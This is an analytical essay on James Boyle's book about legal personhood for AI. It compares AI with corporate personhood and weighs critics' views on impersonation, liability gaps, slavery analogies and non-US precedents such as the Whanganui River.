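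Boyle cites a count of the 604 cases that the Supreme Court decided under the Fourteenth Amendment between 1868 and 1912. Of these, 28 (less than 5 percent) involved African Americans and 312 (just over half) involved corporations. Winkler gives the same case counts for both groups and adds that the Court used corporate rights to strike down many laws regulating business in the period when it upheld racial segregation.

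The count shows who went to court under the amendment, but not who won. In *Rights for Machines?* (2024), an interview with Steve Grumbine for Macro N Cheese, Boyle said that corporations brought most of the suits under the equal protection clause. The count can't support that narrower claim, because it covers the whole amendment and companies also relied on due process, but his main point still holds.

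Drayson describes Boyle's history of corporate personhood as a poorly supported accident at best and a conspiracy at worst. Much of it looks more like ordinary legal strategy. Corporate lawyers brought cases for Chinese immigrants alongside cases for companies, and sympathetic federal judges used both to read "person" broadly. If so, that history is a better guide to the future than if it had been an accident, because other lawyers can copy a strategy.

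### What this history suggests about AI

*Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* (Boyle, 2024), an extract from the chapter, explains why Boyle treats corporate personhood as a preview of how AI might be treated. Courts and scholars never agreed on what a corporation is. Some called it a legal fiction, others a real entity, and others a bundle of contracts. They often decided first and justified their decisions afterwards, and Boyle expects them to do the same with AI.

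He also separates the question of whether a being has legal status from the question of which rights come with it. People could agree to make Hal a legal person for economic reasons and still disagree about whether Hal should be free to lobby, give money to campaigns or even vote one day.

In an early opinion, the Supreme Court called the corporation an "artificial being" with only the properties its charter gave it, and said these did not include political power. But in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporations' independent election spending. Boyle therefore has some sympathy for those who protested against the European Parliament's proposal for "electronic persons". The proposal's sponsor, Mady Delvaux, insisted that the status was a legal fiction like a corporation's and had nothing to do with human rights for robots. Boyle thinks the protesters may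 have been right to suspect that a convenient label could grow into something more.

The extract mistakenly attributes the "artificial being" passage to Justice Joseph Story. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote it, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the words, but a reviewer from a law school would probably have caught the mistake.

Boyle does not object to corporate personhood as such. He told Grumbine that letting companies and unions sue and be sued is an efficient way for people to take risks together, and that progressives can talk carelessly about corporate personhood. He worries more about corporations having political rights. Gleick blurs this distinction when he calls corporate personhood a fiction "at which it is reasonable to take offense", since few people would object to being able to sue a company.

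An AI might benefit from this history without gaining any new status. Drayson reports Boyle's suggestion that a corporation under an AI's exclusive control could serve as its "sock puppet". The corporation would already have legal powers and constitutional rights. Company law may require human directors, but they could agree to follow the AI's decisions. Lee uses the same term for the reverse, an AI that a company uses as its tool. Outsiders might find it hard to tell which was controlling the other.

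In his September 2025 keynote at Elon University, Boyle warned that digital entities able to sue and be sued could become immortal, amoral super-actors, a prospect he called "Citizens United on steroids". But Rainie reports that he also reminded his audience, many of them university staff, that the same legal framework protects universities and nonprofits, so a law that simply abolished corporate rights would harm them too.

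### Impersonation and other present harms

Gleick praises the book but thinks that machines impersonating people are for now a greater danger than bigotry against machines. Amazon's marketplace is full of AI-generated books by invented authors with fake profiles and reviews, and libraries have bought some of them. Automated accounts on X promote cryptocurrency scams and spread disinformation. Meta briefly ran an Instagram account for "Liv", a supposed Black mother of two, with fake snapshots of her children. Karen Attiah of the *Washington Post* knew that Liv was a bot but still asked it why its creators didn't hire Black people. Gleick also objects to chatbots saying "I", which he calls a lie that their programmers built in.

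These harms are real, and Gleick disagrees with Boyle about their priority. He does not say that Boyle denies them. Boyle doesn't seem to have replied to Gleick, but he had discussed a similar complaint with Grumbine in December 2024, seven months before Gleick's essay. He imagined Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of technology companies, asking why Boyle was philosophising about rights for machines while companies were using AI to replace workers with something worse.

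Boyle said he shared Doctorow's concerns about hype and workers. He cited a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine made poorer thread than its rivals, but women and children could operate it, so owners could avoid an organised male workforce. But Boyle didn't think he had to choose between these concerns and personhood. He joked that sympathy for animals does not use up the disk space he needs for his granny. He also recalled marches for nuclear disarmament where people who raised global warming were loudly told that nuclear war mattered more.

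The marches show how badly people can rank dangers, but the example is selective, because people forget the minor worries they were right to ignore. Sympathy may also be easier to divide among causes than legislators' time. If Congress had only one afternoon for AI, scams and fake authors would deserve it more than Hal. But a book does not take up legislators' time, and Boyle told Grumbine he wanted the discussion to start before people had taken sides.

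The two problems also overlap, since a machine that passes for human can more easily win misplaced sympathy. A rule that AI systems must identify themselves would help with both. It would make sense even if Hal were conscious, because a conscious machine could still cheat people by posing as a human. Gleick notes that Joe Biden's executive order on AI provided for labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, and that Donald Trump rescinded the order.

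Gleick also warns about AI systems that decide bail, assess loan applications and guide attack drones. These can do serious harm without pretending to be anyone, so they are better evidence for human checks on automated decisions than for his claim about impersonation.

Gleick also wrote in July 2025 that chatbots rearrange fragments of existing text without going beyond them. That description fits poorly with the new mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026. His argument about impersonation doesn't depend on it, because a fake author deceives readers about who wrote a book however original the book is, and more capable machines impersonate authors more convincingly. The description matters more to his view that conscious machines remain science fiction, which is his reason for putting Boyle's question second.

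### Who would answer for an AI

Lee fears that companies would use AI personhood to escape blame. If the law treated an inscrutable AI as a person, its maker could blame an accident on the independent decision of an entity it could neither control nor understand. This would create a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and no human or company has to answer for it. Lee expects AI personhood to become a "perfect legal shield" against liability for large companies, which could also gain a stronger political voice from it.

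An airline has already tried something similar. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger brought a claim after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about fares. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this idea and ordered Air Canada to pay.

But making an AI a person would not by itself excuse anyone. Employees are persons, yet their employers still have to pay for much of the harm employees do at work. Shielding an AI's maker would take a further rule that limited its liability, much as company law protects shareholders, who normally lose no more than they invested. Boyle had already raised this in the extract, where he asks whether an AI's creators should be able to cap their losses, and when courts should "pierce the veil" and hold them responsible. Lee is right that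 these questions need answers.

Lee considers AI more dangerous than a corporation because a corporation has human members, whereas an AI might be a "subjectless shell" that only performs the commands of capital. This combines two problems. If an AI only follows a company's commands, people gave those commands, and the difficulty is proving what they ordered. If it does something that nobody ordered, no one may be obviously at fault. Lee wants AI systems to be explainable, which would help investigators in both cases. Victims might gain more from strict liability, which would make a system's operator pay for the harm it caused even if nobody had been careless and nobody could explain the decision.

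Even without AI personhood, a company could also get much of the protection that Lee fears. It could put a risky system in a subsidiary with little money, so that victims might win in court and still collect nothing. The AI would remain the company's property. Courts can sometimes hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts, so this protection isn't perfect either, but it is already available.

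Drayson observes that Boyle spends less time on why an AI-run company might be a problem than on how companies acquired their rights. The extract supports her, since it lists many questions about what an AI person could do but answers few. She partly explains the problem herself when she doubts whether beings that cannot die, feel pain or have any moral investment should have free speech rights. An AI-run company could also accumulate property indefinitely, and the state could not imprison it.

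Boyle's interviews and talks don't fill this gap. He didn't explain in detail what an AI-run company would do or how the law could stop it, either in his warning at Elon or when he told Grumbine that progressives might see AI rights as a "Trojan horse." Grumbine also asked what would prevent a faction from building a million centrally programmed robots and giving them the vote. Boyle replied by discussing whether it would be ethical to design machines that fell just short of deserving rights, which is an interesting problem but doesn't answer the question.

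### Slavery and the interests of the powerful

Splice Today's reviewer finds the book's mentions of slavery and colonialism too brief. The reviewer argues that anyone thinking about nonhuman persons should know how and why people refused to recognise other human beings as persons, and how the interests of the rich and powerful shape such decisions. The reviewer admires Boyle's focus on good-faith arguments but fears it will make the book less relevant to future debates.

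This gives slightly too little credit to the corporations chapter, where Boyle describes how railroads used an amendment meant for formerly enslaved people for their own benefit. But the railroads wanted the law to recognise a new kind of person, and slaveholders wanted it to refuse recognition, for the same reason: to protect their property. Companies that own AI could want both, with full rights for the firms that AI runs and none for the AI itself.

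Boyle had considered the comparison with slavery long before, in *Endowed by Their Creator?* (Boyle, 2011). He recalled that opponents of equal rights had called women and African Americans deficient in reason or subordinate according to the Bible. He thought the answer was conceptually simple, even if the political struggle was hard, because the people concerned were human, and Hal could not give that answer. This difference is a good reason not to treat slavery as a direct precedent for AI, but it doesn't address the reviewer's point about who gains from where the line is drawn.

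The 2011 article did depict some of those interests through Vanna, a fictional sex doll genetically engineered with human DNA and the nervous system of a worm. Her inventor's lawyers call her "non-human" in the patent application because the US Patent Office announced in 1987 that the Constitution prohibits property rights in human beings. The biotechnology industry defends the patent by warning that regulation would be disastrous for medical research.

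In December 2024, four months before the Splice Today review, Boyle told Grumbine that he worried about technology that disempowers workers, but that his book was about the moral issues. That describes the book's scope fairly, but the focus on moral issues fits less well with his wish to understand how people will actually argue about personhood, since people with money at stake will do much of the arguing.

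The United States has a colonial history of its own, so Boyle's focus on the country doesn't explain why he says so little about colonialism. In the *Insular Cases*, which began in 1901, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not fully apply in Puerto Rico and other new territories. Boyle has discussed the book with three scholars from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez. According to the New Books Network's *James Boyle, "The Line"*, a group there that studies what decolonial approaches can add to scientific knowledge sponsored the conversation.

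### Law outside the United States

Splice Today reports that Boyle limits himself to American legal cases because he wants to write specifically about how American society will approach new kinds of persons. Drayson says he admits this limit, and she accepts that one book could not cover the whole world, though she would welcome a similar study of China. The American focus dates from the start of the project, when Boyle wrote his 2011 article for a series on the future of the US Constitution.

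The Splice Today reviewer is not convinced, because what other societies decide about AI will affect America. Boyle had made a similar point when he told Grumbine that much of the technology would come from other countries, whose developers might have different goals and morals. Even if Americans agreed among themselves, he said, others might not.

The book's American focus also leaves out some useful comparisons. Boyle's chapter on animals discusses Tommy, a chimpanzee whose lawyers asked New York courts for a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention. The courts refused, but Splice Today points out that a court in Buenos Aires granted personhood to a great ape. Boyle told Grumbine that his research had persuaded him to support a higher status for great apes, short of full personhood. The Argentine case could have helped him examine what such a ruling changes in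 practice.

The reviewer's example of whales is weaker. In 2024, Indigenous leaders, including the Māori king, declared whales and dolphins legal persons, but the declaration did not bind governments. The reviewer wrongly describes it as a treaty between New Zealand and other Pacific island nations.

The legal status of some rivers is the best argument for looking abroad. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act for it, after a long campaign by Māori who regard the river as an ancestor. The law doesn't depend on the river having a mind, and commercial convenience doesn't explain it, so neither empathy nor efficiency describes it very well. An AI might one day gain legal standing similarly, because of what it meant to a particular community.
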